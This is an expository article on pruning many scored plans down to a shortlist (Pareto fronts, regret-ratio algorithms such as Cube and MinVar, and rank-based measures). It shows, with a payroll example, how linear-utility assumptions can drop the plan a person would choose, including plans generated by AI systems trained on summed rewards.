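# How shortlisting by scores can discard the plan a person would choose

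## From many scored plans to a short list

Multi-criteria decision making is the study of choices among options that differ in several respects, such as building plans that differ in cost and construction time. When there are too many options for a person to look at them all, say fifty thousand, the usual practice is to score each one on a few attributes, remove most of them with a rule based on those scores, and let the person choose from the rest.

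A *plan* is one of the candidate courses of action that one or more systems have generated. A *scored attribute* is a property of plans that the system measures as a number, with higher meant to be better (a cost, for example, is scored as a saving). A plan's *score vector* lists its scores in a fixed order. *Pruning* means removing plans before the person sees them, by a rule that uses only their scores. The *shortlist* is the set of plans the person sees. An *unscored concern* is something the person cares about that no scored attribute measures.

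Pruning rules commonly come with one of two guarantees. Some rules drop a plan only if another plan beats it on the scores. Others ensure that anyone who chooses from the shortlist loses at most a small share of the satisfaction that the full set would have given. Computer scientists have proved guarantees of both kinds, and the proofs are sound, but they rest on assumptions about what the person wants. Someone whose wants do not fit those assumptions can lose the plan they would have chosen, even when the procedure runs correctly.

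Generative models can produce plans in bulk. In notes on complex, consequential problems, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Eric Drexler proposed the open agency model as an alternative to a single AI agent that holds a goal, devises a plan and carries it out. His model separates these roles. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose diverse plans, other systems compare and criticise the plans and help select among them, and others carry out the selected plan in bounded steps, with budgets and monitoring. One large model could fill several of these roles. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler assigns the choice among plans to people, with AI systems as advisers that identify problems and clarify trade-offs. In routine operation, most of the generated plans are discarded. Drexler does not specify a rule for discarding them, though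 he notes that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. People's control over the outcome depends a good deal on that rule.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a firm wants to replace its payroll system. A planning system has generated four plans and scored each from 0 to 10 on savings and on speed, in that order: A (10, 2), B (2, 10), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4). The firm could undo only plan D afterwards, and neither score reflects this.

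One plan *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Here C dominates D, because C scores 5 on both attributes and D scores 4. No other plan dominates another. A saves more than C but is slower, and B is faster than C but saves less. The plans that no other plan dominates form the *Pareto front*, here A, B and C. Database researchers call this set the skyline, and older planning papers call it the noninferior set.

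Dominance can leave many comparisons unsettled. *Efficient Processing of k-regret Minimization Queries with Theoretical Guarantees* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) lists the 16 basketball players from the 2009 regular season whom no other player dominates on points, rebounds and steals. Kevin Durant had more points than LeBron James (2,472 against 2,258) and more rebounds (623 against 554), but James had more steals (125 against 112), so neither dominates the other, and both are on the list.

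A *utility function* gives each plan a number so that the person prefers the plan with the higher number. It is *monotone* if raising one score while the others stay the same never lowers that number. Pruning down to the Pareto front is harmless for anyone with a monotone utility. If the rule dropped such a person's favourite plan, some plan on the front is at least as good on every score, so its utility is at least as high and the person can take that one instead. *Rank-Regret Minimization* (Xiao and Li, 2021) describes the front as the smallest set that holds the best option for every monotone utility. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) states the underlying principle more boldly, saying that any rational decision maker will prefer an object that is better on all features. Applied to the payroll plans, that would make it irrational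 to want D.

The practical problem with the front is its size, since several thousand plans would be too many for a shortlist. Agarwal and colleagues point out that every object in a database can lie on the front, even with only two attributes, and that the front grows quickly as attributes are added, especially when objects that score high on one attribute tend to score low on another.

### Weighted sums and the regret ratio

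Assuming more about the person can shorten the list. The most common assumption is that their utility is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of the scores with no negative weight. If the firm puts weight *w* on savings and 1 − *w* on speed, plan A has utility 2 + 8*w*, plan B has 10 − 8*w*, and plan C has 5 whatever the weight. A plan is *supported* if it is best for at least one linear utility. A and B are supported, but C is not, because at least one of A and B has utility 6 or more at every weight.

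If the system knew a person's weights, it could rank all the plans and show the top few, which database researchers call a top-*k* query. People seldom know their weights, though. In *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010) looked for a method that would not need them. In their running example, a buyer named Alice wants a car with high mileage and high power, and a dealer has five cars.

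| Car | Miles per gallon | Horsepower | Utility to Alice (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Prius | 51 | 134 | 117.4 |
| Honda Civic Hybrid | 40 | 110 | 96.0 |
| Ford Fusion | 41 | 191 | 161.0 |
| Nissan Altima Hybrid | 35 | 198 | 165.4 |
| Volkswagen Jetta TDI | 30 | 140 | 118.0 |

Alice weighs mileage at 0.2 and horsepower at 0.8, though the dealer does not know it. If she sees all five cars she takes the Altima, with a utility of 165.4. If the dealer shows her only the Prius and the Civic, the best she can do is the Prius, at 117.4. She has lost 48 out of 165.4. That share, 0.29, is her *regret ratio*:

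regret ratio = 1 − (best utility on the shortlist ÷ best utility among all plans)

It runs from 0, when the shortlist contains something as good as her favourite, to 1, when the shortlist is worthless to her. *GRMR* (2020), a paper on a generalised form of the problem, also requires the best option to have positive utility, since otherwise the division makes no sense.

The dealer does not know who will walk in, so he considers the *maximum regret ratio*, the largest regret ratio over every utility function in an assumed class. Nanongkai and colleagues first take a toy class of four buyers, whose weights on mileage and power are 0.2 and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.8 and 0.2. If the dealer shows the Prius and the Civic, their regret ratios are 0.29, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.05, so the maximum is 0.29. If the class is widened to all linear utilities, the maximum rises to 0.32. The worst-off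 buyer is then the one who cares only about power, and who gets 134 horsepower when 198 was available. A maximum regret ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class it covers.

### The Cube algorithm

Nanongkai and colleagues showed that a single list of fixed length can keep every buyer with a linear utility reasonably content, however large the stock. They proved this with a procedure they named Cube. Let *d* be the number of scored attributes and *k* the number of places on the shortlist, with *k* at least *d* and all scores positive.

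1. For each attribute except the last, put the plan with the highest score on that attribute on the list, and note the score. Call it *c*ᵢ for attribute *i*. This uses at most *d* − 1 places.
2. Compute *t*, the whole-number part of (*k* − *d* + 1)^(1/(*d* − 1)).
3. On each attribute except the last, cut the range from 0 to *c*ᵢ into *t* equal intervals. The intervals together divide the plans into *t*^(*d* − 1) buckets, and plans in the same bucket have similar scores on everything but the last attribute.
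4. From each bucket that contains any plans, add the one with the highest score on the last attribute.

With five cars and three places, *t* is 2. The Prius goes on the list for its 51 miles per gallon. All five cars are above the cut of 25.5 miles per gallon, and the Altima goes on the list because it has the most horsepower among them. One place is left unused. The buyer who fares worst with this list weighs mileage at 0.8 and power at 0.2. For that buyer, the Ford Fusion scores highest, at 71.0, and both listed cars score 67.6, a loss of just under 5 per cent.

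Cube can again list up to three of the payroll plans. Plan A goes on the list because it has the highest savings. The cut on savings falls at 5, which puts B, C and D in the lower bucket, and Cube picks B because it is the fastest of them. Cube therefore returns A and B. The maximum regret ratio over all linear utilities, which Cube was built to control, is exactly zero, so the firm has lost nothing by that measure.

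The general theorem is that the maximum regret ratio of Cube's list, over all linear utilities, is at most

(*d* − 1) / (⌊(*k* − *d* + 1)^(1/(*d* − 1))⌋ + *d* − 1)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For two attributes this reduces to 1/*k*. Ten places guarantee that no buyer with a linear utility loses more than 10 per cent.

Let *p* be the buyer's favourite among all plans, and let *s* be the plan that Cube kept from *p*'s bucket. On the last attribute, *s* is at least as good as *p*. On every other attribute, *p* is ahead by at most the width of an interval, *c*ᵢ/*t*. Multiplying each gap by the buyer's weight *v*ᵢ and adding them up shows that the buyer's loss is at most (*d* − 1)/*t* times the largest of the products *v*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. For each of these attributes, step 1 also put on the list a plan that scores *c*ᵢ, whose utility is at least *v*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. So the loss is at most (*d* − 1)/*t*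 times the utility of the buyer's best plan on the list. Dividing the loss by the sum of the loss and that utility gives the bound. The proof relies on linearity, which makes utility a sum of separate contributions, one per attribute, so that plans with nearly equal scores have nearly equal utility. This fails for a buyer who insists on at least 50 miles per gallon, because a tiny difference in score can decide whether a plan is acceptable.

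The formula does not include the total number of plans, so Cube makes the same number of buckets for a hundred plans as for ten million. Additional plans fall into existing buckets. This makes the result attractive to anyone who can generate plans easily, since they can keep adding more without lengthening the list or weakening the guarantee.

### How good the bound is

The shortlist needed to limit the loss grows rapidly with the number of attributes. To hold the worst loss to 10 per cent, the formula requires 10 places with two attributes, 326 with three, 19,686 with four and more than 184 million with six. With six attributes and 20 places, the theorem guarantees only that the loss will be no more than 83 per cent.

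In the experiments that Nanongkai and colleagues ran, the losses were far smaller. They tested Cube against a heuristic called Greedy, which begins with the plan that is best on the first attribute and then adds plans one at a time. In each round, it finds the weights under which each unlisted plan beats the current list by the widest margin, then adds the plan with the widest margin. On artificial data with 10,000 items and up to six attributes, 20 places kept Greedy's maximum regret ratio at or below 16 per cent. With ten places, the best method stayed under 1 per cent on three of four real datasets. On the fourth, which had nine attributes, Greedy's maximum regret ratio was almost 17 per cent. Nanongkai and colleagues concluded that a list about twice as long as the number of attributes is enough in practice to keep the loss under 20 per cent. They computed the worst case over all linear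 utilities and did not involve any buyers, so the experiments show how loose the bound is but didn't test whether linear utilities describe people.

Nanongkai and colleagues showed that no method can promise a better rate than 1/*k*² for two attributes. Their example places the options evenly along a quarter-circle, where each is some buyer's favourite and any short list must leave a gap. Agarwal and colleagues later gave a construction that matches the worst-case limit for any fixed number of attributes. For a permitted loss ε, the list it needs grows as (1/ε)^((*d* − 1)/2), while Cube's grows as (1/ε)^(*d* − 1). With six attributes, halving the permitted loss makes the list about 6 times as long, compared with 32 times for Cube. Liao, Lall and colleagues report in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) that the newer Sphere algorithm also attains the best possible rate and performs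 well in tests, but slows down badly as attributes are added and still needs at least as many places on the list as there are attributes. Finding the very best list of a given length is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. All of these methods still assume that utilities are linear.

Xiao and Li raise a different objection, to the regret ratio itself. Multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change the shortlist, so it makes no difference whether fuel economy is in miles per gallon or kilometres per litre, but adding a constant can change the ratio. Suppose the firm sees only plan A and cares only about speed. It gets a speed of 2 where 10 was available, a regret ratio of 80 per cent. If the system instead reports speed on a scale that starts at 90, A scores 92 and B scores 100, and the regret ratio for the same plans drops to 8 per cent. Many scores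 that a planning system assigns have no natural zero, so what a promise to keep the loss under 10 per cent means for them depends partly on the scale. Xiao and Li also doubt that people can interpret the ratio. Wines are rated out of 100, and shops almost never sell one rated below 80, yet a buyer who ends up with a wine just under that line has a regret ratio of only about 0.2.

Their alternative is to measure rank, the position of the best listed option in the buyer's own ordering of all the options. Rank does not change when someone moves the zero of a scale. But it lacks the feature that made Cube attractive, because Xiao and Li prove that for any list of *r* places there are collections of *n* options in which some buyer's best listed option ranks on the order of *n*/*r*. On the quarter-circle, ten well-spaced options out of a million leave some buyer with roughly their hundred-thousandth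 choice, yet that buyer loses only about 0.3 per cent of utility. Whether that buyer has been badly served depends on whether the utility numbers mean anything to them, which the mathematics cannot settle.

### The guarantee with its premises

The guarantees for Cube and the Pareto front both assume that the person's preference among the plans depends only on the scores. If a linear utility represents that preference, the best plan on Cube's shortlist falls short of the best plan overall by at most the share the formula gives. If a monotone utility represents it, the best plan on the Pareto front is as good as the best plan overall.

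A wider class of utilities covers more people but needs a longer list. If one assumes very little about the shape of a preference, one is left with the Pareto front, which covers every monotone utility. Nanongkai and colleagues call their techniques "very specific to linear utility functions" and say that they would ideally like a bound for all monotone ones. But they call options that are not optimal under any linear utility *junk points*, and they count it as a virtue of the regret ratio that adding or removing such points leaves it unchanged, since a car dealer then cannot manipulate the list by stocking cars nobody wants. Plan C is junk by that definition, although it lies on the Pareto front and some buyers might well want a plan that does tolerably on both counts.

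Xiao and Li defend using linear functions by citing earlier work in which such functions modelled people's trade-offs well. Liao and colleagues offer narrower evidence, on how many attributes matter to people at all. They showed 30 people sets of options from three datasets, of cars, houses and basketball players, and asked which attributes they had considered. For the cars, which had 57 attributes, 12 of the 30 named exactly three, and across all the datasets more than 80 per cent named five or fewer. This makes it plausible that a few scores account for most of a person's preference, but it doesn't show that people add those scores up. Because participants chose from the attributes in the data, the survey also could not detect concerns about anything the data left out.

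The premise that preference depends only on the scores is easy to overlook because a utility function takes only a score vector as its input. It implies that everyone is indifferent between plans with the same scores. A firm that prefers C to A and B satisfies the premise, and although its utility is not linear, a wider class of functions would include it. If a firm prefers D because it could undo D, the scores (4, 4) don't reflect that reason, so no function of savings and speed can express it. Pruning to the Pareto front removes the only reversible plan before anyone at the firm has seen it.

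## Preferences that are not a weighted sum

A firm can prefer plan C to A and B even if its preference depends only on the savings and speed scores and rises with each. Cube still drops C, yet the maximum regret ratio over linear utilities is zero. This is because, for any weighted sum of the two scores, some plan that Cube keeps scores at least as high as C. How much the firm loses depends on how it combines the scores.

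### Why no weights select plan C

If the four payroll plans are plotted with savings on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, points of equal utility for given weights lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. Moving the line away from (0, 0) raises the utility, so the best plan is the last one the line touches. With equal weights, the line passes C, whose scores add up to 10, before it touches A and B together, where the scores add up to 12. More weight on savings makes the line steeper, so that it touches A last, and more weight on speed makes it flatter, so that it touches B last. C lies below the straight line joining A and B, so it is never the last point touched, whatever the weights.

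A plan lies in such a hollow exactly when some average of plans' scores, in equal or unequal shares, beats it on every attribute. For example, the average of A's and B's scores is (6, 6), which beats C on both attributes, even if no plan has those scores. The weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, so for any weights, at least one of A and B scores at least as high as (6, 6) and therefore higher than C. The same argument works for any number of attributes and plans. Conversely, if no average of plans beats a given plan on every score, a standard theorem about separating convex sets shows that some non-negative weights make that plan the best, perhaps in a tie.

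This rules out many compromises. Any plan whose savings and speed scores both lie between 2 and 10 is undominated by A and B, because it is faster than A and saves more than B. But if its two scores add up to less than 12, it is unsupported, so no weights will select it. Those plans fill half of the square between A and B on the graph paper.

In *RRR*, a paper on shortlists judged by rank, Asudeh, Nazi and colleagues (2018) describe the supported plans as the linear counterpart of the Pareto front, the smallest set sure to contain every linear user's favourite. Three of the seven items in their worked example are on the front, with scores of (0.91, 0.43), (0.67, 0.60) and (0.46, 0.72). The middle item is only just supported. If its second score were 0.58 instead of 0.60, it would still be on the front, but no linear user would put it first.

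### How much a non-linear user loses

Two simple ways of combining the scores show what a firm could lose. The firm might multiply savings by speed, so that a low score on either greatly reduces the plan's overall score. Or it might judge each plan by the worse of its two scores.

| Plan | Savings | Speed | Average of the two | Product | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
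| B | 2 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Regret ratio if only A and B are on the list | | | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The firm that judges by the worse score would rather have D, a dominated plan, than either plan on the shortlist.

The linear guarantee does not limit these losses. Suppose the scores were A (100, 1), B (1, 100) and C (50, 50). C is still unsupported, since its scores add up to 100 while those of A and B add up to 101 each, so a list of A and B still has zero linear regret. The firm that multiplies the scores now loses 96 per cent, and the firm that looks at the worse score loses 98 per cent.

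These percentages depend on the numbers chosen to represent a preference as well as on the preference itself. A firm that ranks plans by the square root of the product makes the same choices as one that ranks them by the product, but its regret ratio from seeing only A and B is 11 per cent instead of 20.

### No bound covers every monotone utility

A shortlist can limit the loss for everyone whose utility is monotone only if it contains the entire Pareto front.

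Let *q* be any plan on the front, and suppose the shortlist omits *q* and every plan with the same scores. Define a utility that is 1 for every plan at least as good as *q* on every score, and 0 for all others. This utility is monotone, because raising a plan's scores can never change its utility from 1 to 0. Plan *q* has utility 1. A listed plan with utility 1 would be at least as good as *q* on every score and better on at least one, so it would dominate *q*, which is impossible because *q* is on the front. Every listed plan therefore has utility 0, and the regret ratio is 1, the worst possible value.

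The result does not depend on the abrupt jump in this utility, although a requirement that every plan reach a set of minimum scores comes close to such a jump. If we square the utility of the firm that judges by the worse score, its choices stay the same, but its regret ratio from seeing only A and B rises from 60 to 84 per cent. With the fifth power it is 99 per cent. All these versions are monotone utilities, so whenever somebody strictly prefers a missing plan to everything on the list, some monotone utility has the same preferences and a regret ratio close to 100 per cent.

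A useful bound must therefore restrict the utility values, not only how people rank plans. Weighted sums do this automatically, since doubling every score doubles the utility. Most work on curved utilities uses a similar condition.

### Bounds for particular curved utilities

Faulkner, Brackenbury and Lall (2015), in *k-Regret Queries with Nonlinear Utilities*, extended the regret problem from weighted sums to three other families of functions. Two of them still add up one contribution per attribute, but as the score rises, that contribution grows more and more slowly (the concave family) or faster and faster (the convex family). *Giving the Right Answer* (2022), an overview of such queries, describes the benefit of this extension as being able to model diminishing returns, where a person loses interest in further increases as an attribute grows.

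The third family comes from economics, where it goes by the name of constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With a weight *α*ⱼ on each score *p*ⱼ and a parameter *b*, the utility is

(*α*₁*p*₁^*b* + … + *α*_d *p*_d^*b*)^(1/*b*)

At *b* = 1 the CES function is a weighted sum. As *b* approaches 0, with weights summing to 1, it becomes a product of powers of the scores, and as *b* falls far below zero it approaches the worst score. The higher *b* is, the better a strength on one attribute makes up for a weakness on another. In the payroll example, some CES user prefers C to the other plans once *b* drops below about 0.35. At *b* = 0.1 and equal weights, a firm that sees only A and B loses about 8 per cent, so leaving out C does little harm when the preference is only mildly curved.

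Qi, Zuo and colleagues (2018), in *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions*, tightened the bound that Faulkner and colleagues had proved for CES utilities with *b* between 0 and 1. Their maximum regret ratio for a single value of *b* is at most

*d*^(1/*b*) / (*t* + *d*^(1/*b*))

where *t* is the number of intervals per attribute, which Cube also uses. For two attributes, *t* is one less than the number of places. With *b* = 0.5 the bound is 67 per cent for three places and 17 per cent for twenty. Holding it to 10 per cent takes 37 places at *b* = 0.5 and 9,217 at *b* = 0.1, compared with ten places for linear utilities. The proof does not cover *b* at or below zero, so it leaves out the firm that judges by the worse score.

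#### Multiplicative utilities

Qi and colleagues mainly study preferences that multiply scores. They raise each score to a non-negative power, with the powers adding up to at most 1, and multiply the results. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. They argue that it fits because an extra unit of an attribute should be worth less as the attribute grows. For example, four more gigabytes of memory greatly improve an old home computer but make no noticeable difference to a large server.

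Their opening example supports this less well than it seems to. It has six computers, with processor speeds from 1.7 to 3.0 and brand recognition from 50 to 90, and a customer who gives each attribute a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum picks the computer with the best-known brand and the slowest processor, while the product picks one that is good on both. This happens because brand recognition is measured in much larger numbers than processor speed, so it dominates the sum. If each attribute is divided by its highest value, the weighted sum with equal weights picks the same computer as the product. Plan C is a cleaner case because no choice of units or weights makes the weighted sum pick it.

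The MinVar algorithm, like Cube, sorts plans into buckets and keeps one per bucket, but it sets the bucket edges so that each interval holds roughly the same number of plans. If places are left over, it divides the plans more finely to fill them. With three places and the payroll plans, Cube lists only A and B. MinVar puts B and D in one bucket and C and A in the other, takes the fastest plan from each, and fills the third place through the finer division, returning A, B and C.

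Qi and colleagues prove their bound much as Nanongkai and colleagues proved the bound for Cube, but use ratios instead of differences. Let *p* be the person's favourite plan and *s* the plan that MinVar kept from the same bucket.

1. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gap between the logarithms of the two utilities is the sum, over the attributes, of each power times ln(*p*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ).
2. For any number *x*, 1 − e^(−*x*) is at most *x*. The regret ratio is therefore no larger than this gap.
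3. On the last attribute *s* is at least as good as *p*, so that term is zero or negative and can go.
4. On each other attribute, if all scores lie between 1 and 2, the two plans differ by at most 1/*t*, and *p*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ is less than 1 + 1/*t*.
5. The powers add up to at most 1, which leaves a maximum regret ratio of at most ln(1 + 1/*t*).

For two attributes, this bound is 41 per cent with three places and about 5 per cent with twenty. It requires scores between 1 and 2, which Qi and colleagues suggest getting by dividing each score by the highest on its attribute and adding 1. But adding 1 changes the preference of a person who multiplies scores. Plan A becomes (2, 1.2), with a product of 2.4, and C becomes (1.5, 1.5), with a product of 2.25. The firm that preferred C now appears to prefer A or B, so the bound applies to this altered preference rather than the firm's own.

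Without the rescaling, the bound becomes ln(1 + (*h* − *l*)/(*tl*)), where *l* and *h* are the lowest and highest scores. For payroll scores from 2 to 10 and three places, the bound is ln 3, or 110 per cent. Xie, Wong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient k-Regret Query Algorithm with Restriction-free Bound for any Dimensionality* that any bound above 1 is uninformative, because no regret ratio can exceed 1.

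Buckets of equal ratio, rather than equal width, would avoid the difficulty. If all scores lie between 1 and 10, the range of every attribute but the last can be cut into 22 intervals, each with a lower end that is at least 90 per cent of its upper end. The shortlist keeps the plan with the highest last score in each bucket. For every plan, it then contains one with at least 90 per cent of that plan's score on every attribute. Nobody therefore loses more than 10 per cent of their utility, provided that it is monotone and falls by no more than a tenth when all scores are cut by a tenth. Weighted sums meet that condition, as do the products that Qi and colleagues study, every CES utility and a utility equal to the lowest score. The shortlist needs 22 places for two attributes and 484 for three. The condition excludes utilities with minimum thresholds, and the method fails when scores can be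 zero.

#### What the tests found

Qi and colleagues compared six methods on artificial data and three real collections. They drew 10,000 random utility functions from each of three families: weighted sums, CES and products. The fronts of the real collections differ greatly in size.

| Dataset | Items | Attributes | Items on the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 20,640 | 7 | 88 |
| Stocks | 122,574 | 5 | 39 |
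| Weather | 566,262 | 13 | 7,947 |

MinVar never had a larger maximum regret ratio than MinWidth, the corresponding bucket method from Faulkner and colleagues. On the basketball data with 50 places, its ratio was up to 56 per cent lower for products. Qi and colleagues also tried MaxDif, a heuristic without a guarantee. It considers only plans on the front and repeatedly adds the one that falls least far short of the other unlisted plans. It came within 0.24 of the best method in every test on real data.

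With 40 places, MaxDif lists the whole front of the stock data, so no user with monotone preferences loses anything. AreaGreedy, another heuristic from Faulkner and colleagues, was up to 0.57 worse than MaxDif with 40 places or more, even though it had room for every undominated stock. When a front is this short, showing all of it is safest. The front of the weather data is too long for that, and with 13 attributes MinVar would need 4,108 places before it could cut each attribute into even two intervals.

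All these tests use random functions in place of people. The largest loss in a sample may be smaller than the true maximum for the family but can't exceed it, and it isn't evidence of how common curved preferences are.

*Giving the Right Answer* describes a proposal to minimise the average regret ratio instead of the largest, on the ground that a worst-case guarantee does little for the typical user. If nine firms in ten add their scores and one judges by the worse score, a list of A and B has an average regret ratio of 6 per cent, though only the tenth firm has any regret. In *Directional Queries*, Paolo Ciaccia and Davide Martinenghi (2024) address the hollows in the front. They found that real datasets often contain undominated items that a weighted sum can hardly retrieve, so they added a term for how far an item lies from the balance that the person's weights imply. With suitable weights,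 any item on the front can then come first.

For weighted sums, the best possible maximum regret ratio shrinks as 1/*k*^(2/(*d* − 1)) with *k* places and *d* attributes, the rate that Sphere attains. For products and CES utilities, Qi and colleagues proved upper bounds that shrink only as 1/*k*^(1/(*d* − 1)), and their lower bound for two attributes is of order 1/*k*². Curved utilities may need much longer lists than weighted sums do, or the upper bounds may be higher than necessary.

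### Rank in place of utility

Squaring a utility changes the regret ratio but not the order of the plans. This is a reason to measure loss by rank, as Xiao and Li do and Asudeh and colleagues did before them. A shortlist has a *rank-regret* of *k* for a class of users if it contains at least one of each user's top *k* plans.

Asudeh and colleagues' algorithms handle only weighted sums. They rely on the fact that if an item ranks *a*-th under one set of weights and *b*-th under another, its rank under any weights in between is at most *a* + *b*. Any rival that beats the item under the in-between weights must also beat it under at least one of the two original sets, because a weighted sum of two negative score differences cannot be positive. Finding the smallest list is NP-complete with three or more attributes, so the general methods are approximations.

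Rank also gives an answer for all monotone utilities, unlike the regret ratio. Call a plan covered if some listed plan scores at least as high on every score. Under a monotone utility, a covered plan can't outrank every plan on the shortlist. The utility that gives 0 to covered plans and 1 to uncovered plans is monotone, and it ranks every uncovered plan above the whole shortlist. The worst possible rank of the best listed plan is therefore one more than the number of uncovered plans.

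For the payroll plans, a list of A and B leaves both C and D uncovered, so a monotone user may get no better than their third choice. A list of A and C leaves only B uncovered, so the user gets at least their second choice. The two-plan list with the best worst case therefore includes C, which weighted sums always discard.

The guarantee is weak when the front is long, since a user could prefer every front plan left off the list to every plan on it. With 20 places and the 7,947 undominated weather records, some monotone user's best listed option ranks 7,928th or lower. That is still within the top 2 per cent of the collection if the list covers the dominated records well, but the user's first choice is missing.

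### The defence of weighted sums

Designers of these methods know that people may not choose by a weighted sum of scores. *Giving the Right Answer* notes that many default to linear utilities because nobody can know the right function beforehand. The survey *Skyline Operators and Regret Minimization Techniques for Managing User Preferences* (2022) goes further and calls non-decreasing linear functions good models, in practice, of how people assign preferences.

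The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for simple sums in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He reviewed studies in which a weighted sum of a few measurements predicted outcomes, such as how well graduate students would do, better than expert judges did. The exact weights mattered little, since equal weights and even random weights with the right signs did well. When a higher value on each measurement is better and the measurements contain some error, adding them up gets most of the ordering right.

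This is good evidence that sums predict well across a whole pool of cases. A shortlist has the harder task of keeping the one plan a person would choose. Consider 100 plans, one for each pair of whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and a firm that multiplies the scores. The plain sum has a correlation of 0.94 with this firm's utility, so a linear model would fit the firm's ratings well. But the sum ranks A and B above C, even though the firm prefers C to both.

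The two results are compatible because most pairs among the 100 plans are easy to compare. One plan is better on both scores, or much better on one and slightly worse on the other, and any sensible rule gets such pairs right. On the front, there are no easy pairs left. Every pair involves a trade-off, and adding and multiplying rank plans differently there. Past choices between plans like C and D are therefore weak evidence of how the firm would choose between C and A, however well a weighted sum fits those choices.

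The loss from using a linear model may be small when a preference is close to a weighted sum, as the 8 per cent loss at *b* = 0.1 suggests, but it is not small for the firm that looks at the worse score. Fitting a linear model across a broad pool would not reveal which kind of firm one is dealing with.

### Language models trained on a sum of rewards

Weighted sums can also affect which plans a system generates, before any pruning starts. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule gives each response a reward and training makes high-reward responses more likely. When there are several rewards, developers commonly add them.

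DeepSeek-AI used a weighted sum of rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model mixed languages while reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language to the reward for correct answers. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. In *GDPO* (2026), Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues found that if the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising the total, responses with quite different combinations of rewards can receive the same training signal. They instead normalise each reward separately and then add them.

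A weighted sum also rules out some responses whatever the weights. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of systems with several goals, uses the term *convex coverage set* for the set of policies sufficient for every linear utility. According to the survey, users with non-linear utilities may need the whole Pareto front of deterministic policies. A deterministic policy is a rule for choosing actions that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Training one model for each of many weight settings aims only at the convex coverage set, even if the goal is to cover every taste.

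The payroll plans show the effect on a model that generates plans. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength *β*, for drifting away from the original model. The best attainable model then produces each plan with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward/*β*)

If the reward is a weighted sum of savings and speed, the better of A and B beats C by at least 1 at every weight. Training therefore divides the odds of C against the better plan by at least e^(1/*β*), which is about 7 when *β* is 0.5. Some weights raise C's odds against A or against B, but no weight raises both. A firm that generates its plans with this model may never see anything like C, and a later pruning rule can't select a plan that was never generated.

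If the reward is instead the sum of the logarithms of the scores, C earns 3.2 and A and B earn 3.0 each, so training favours C. A plan can be unsupported on one scale and supported on another, while the Pareto front stays the same under any rescaling that preserves order. The difficulty with using a non-linear reward is partly practical. Rădulescu and colleagues note that building a non-linear utility into the problem in advance typically makes it intractable, and a weighted sum is convenient because rewards earned at successive steps add up.

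It also matters whether a person judges single results or averages. Rădulescu and colleagues contrast a commuter who keeps to a monthly budget and tolerates some late arrivals with one who cannot be late on any day. A model that produces A half the time and B the other half averages (6, 6), which beats C on both scores and might satisfy the first commuter. A firm replacing its payroll system is like the second commuter, because it will carry out only one plan, and either A or B would leave it with a 2 on one of the scores.

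## When Pareto dominance removes the preferred plan

Showing the firm the whole Pareto front would put plan C back on the payroll shortlist. The front contains a favourite for everyone with a monotone utility, however curved. But even when the front is short enough to read, relying on it is safe only for people who want more of every attribute, whatever level it has already reached. They must also care only about the scores themselves, which are often averages over uncertain outcomes, and their preference between two plans must not depend on which other plans they see. If any of these conditions fails, dropping dominated plans can change what the person ends up with, even though the system has scored every attribute they care about.

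### When more is not better

Rădulescu and colleagues call monotonicity a rather minimal assumption, because it only means that "we always want more of each objective". *GRMR* gives a counterexample from the housing market, where some buyers want to live near traffic for convenience and others want to live far from it for quiet.

Suppose an estate agent scores houses from 0 to 10 on size and on closeness to the main road. A corner house scores (8, 9) and a house on a lane scores (7, 2), so the corner house dominates. A buyer who wants space and quiet might rank houses by size minus closeness, which gives the corner house −1 and the lane house 5. Pruning to the Pareto front removes the lane house before this buyer sees it.

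If every buyer wanted quiet, the agent could score distance from the road instead of closeness, but with both kinds of buyer, neither score suits everyone. The agent could score closeness and distance as two separate attributes, but then one house could dominate another only if both were equally far from the road, so almost no house would be removed. The agent could also compute a separate front for each combination of directions and show all the houses on any of them. That keeps the favourite of everyone who consistently wants more, or consistently wants less, of each attribute. But six attributes need 64 fronts, which together will usually contain far too many houses for a shortlist.

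#### Negative weights

*GRMR* allows for opposite tastes by letting weights be positive or negative. It looks for the shortest list whose maximum regret ratio over all linear utilities stays within a permitted loss. In a small example with two attributes, eight items are each the favourite of some user with a linear utility, but five items are enough to keep every such user's loss within 10 per cent.

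The best available utility must still be positive, but this must now hold for weights of either sign. If all the scores are positive, a buyer who puts a negative weight on everything gets a negative utility from every house. Shifting the scores so that zero lies in the middle of the data fixes this. Geometrically, the point with zero on every attribute must lie strictly inside the convex hull, the smallest region without hollows that contains all the items. *GRMR* describes this condition as often mild, since one can rescale each attribute to run from −1 to 1 and centre the data.

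The payroll plans show that rescaling alone may not be enough. If the lowest score on each attribute becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1, A becomes (1, −1) and B becomes (−1, 1), while C and D fall below zero on both attributes. For a firm with equal weights, the best utility is then zero and the regret ratio is undefined. Setting zero at the average of the four plans, 5.25 on each attribute, fixes this. As Xiao and Li pointed out, though, moving the zero changes the regret ratio, so the promised percentage depends on how the system chose the centre.

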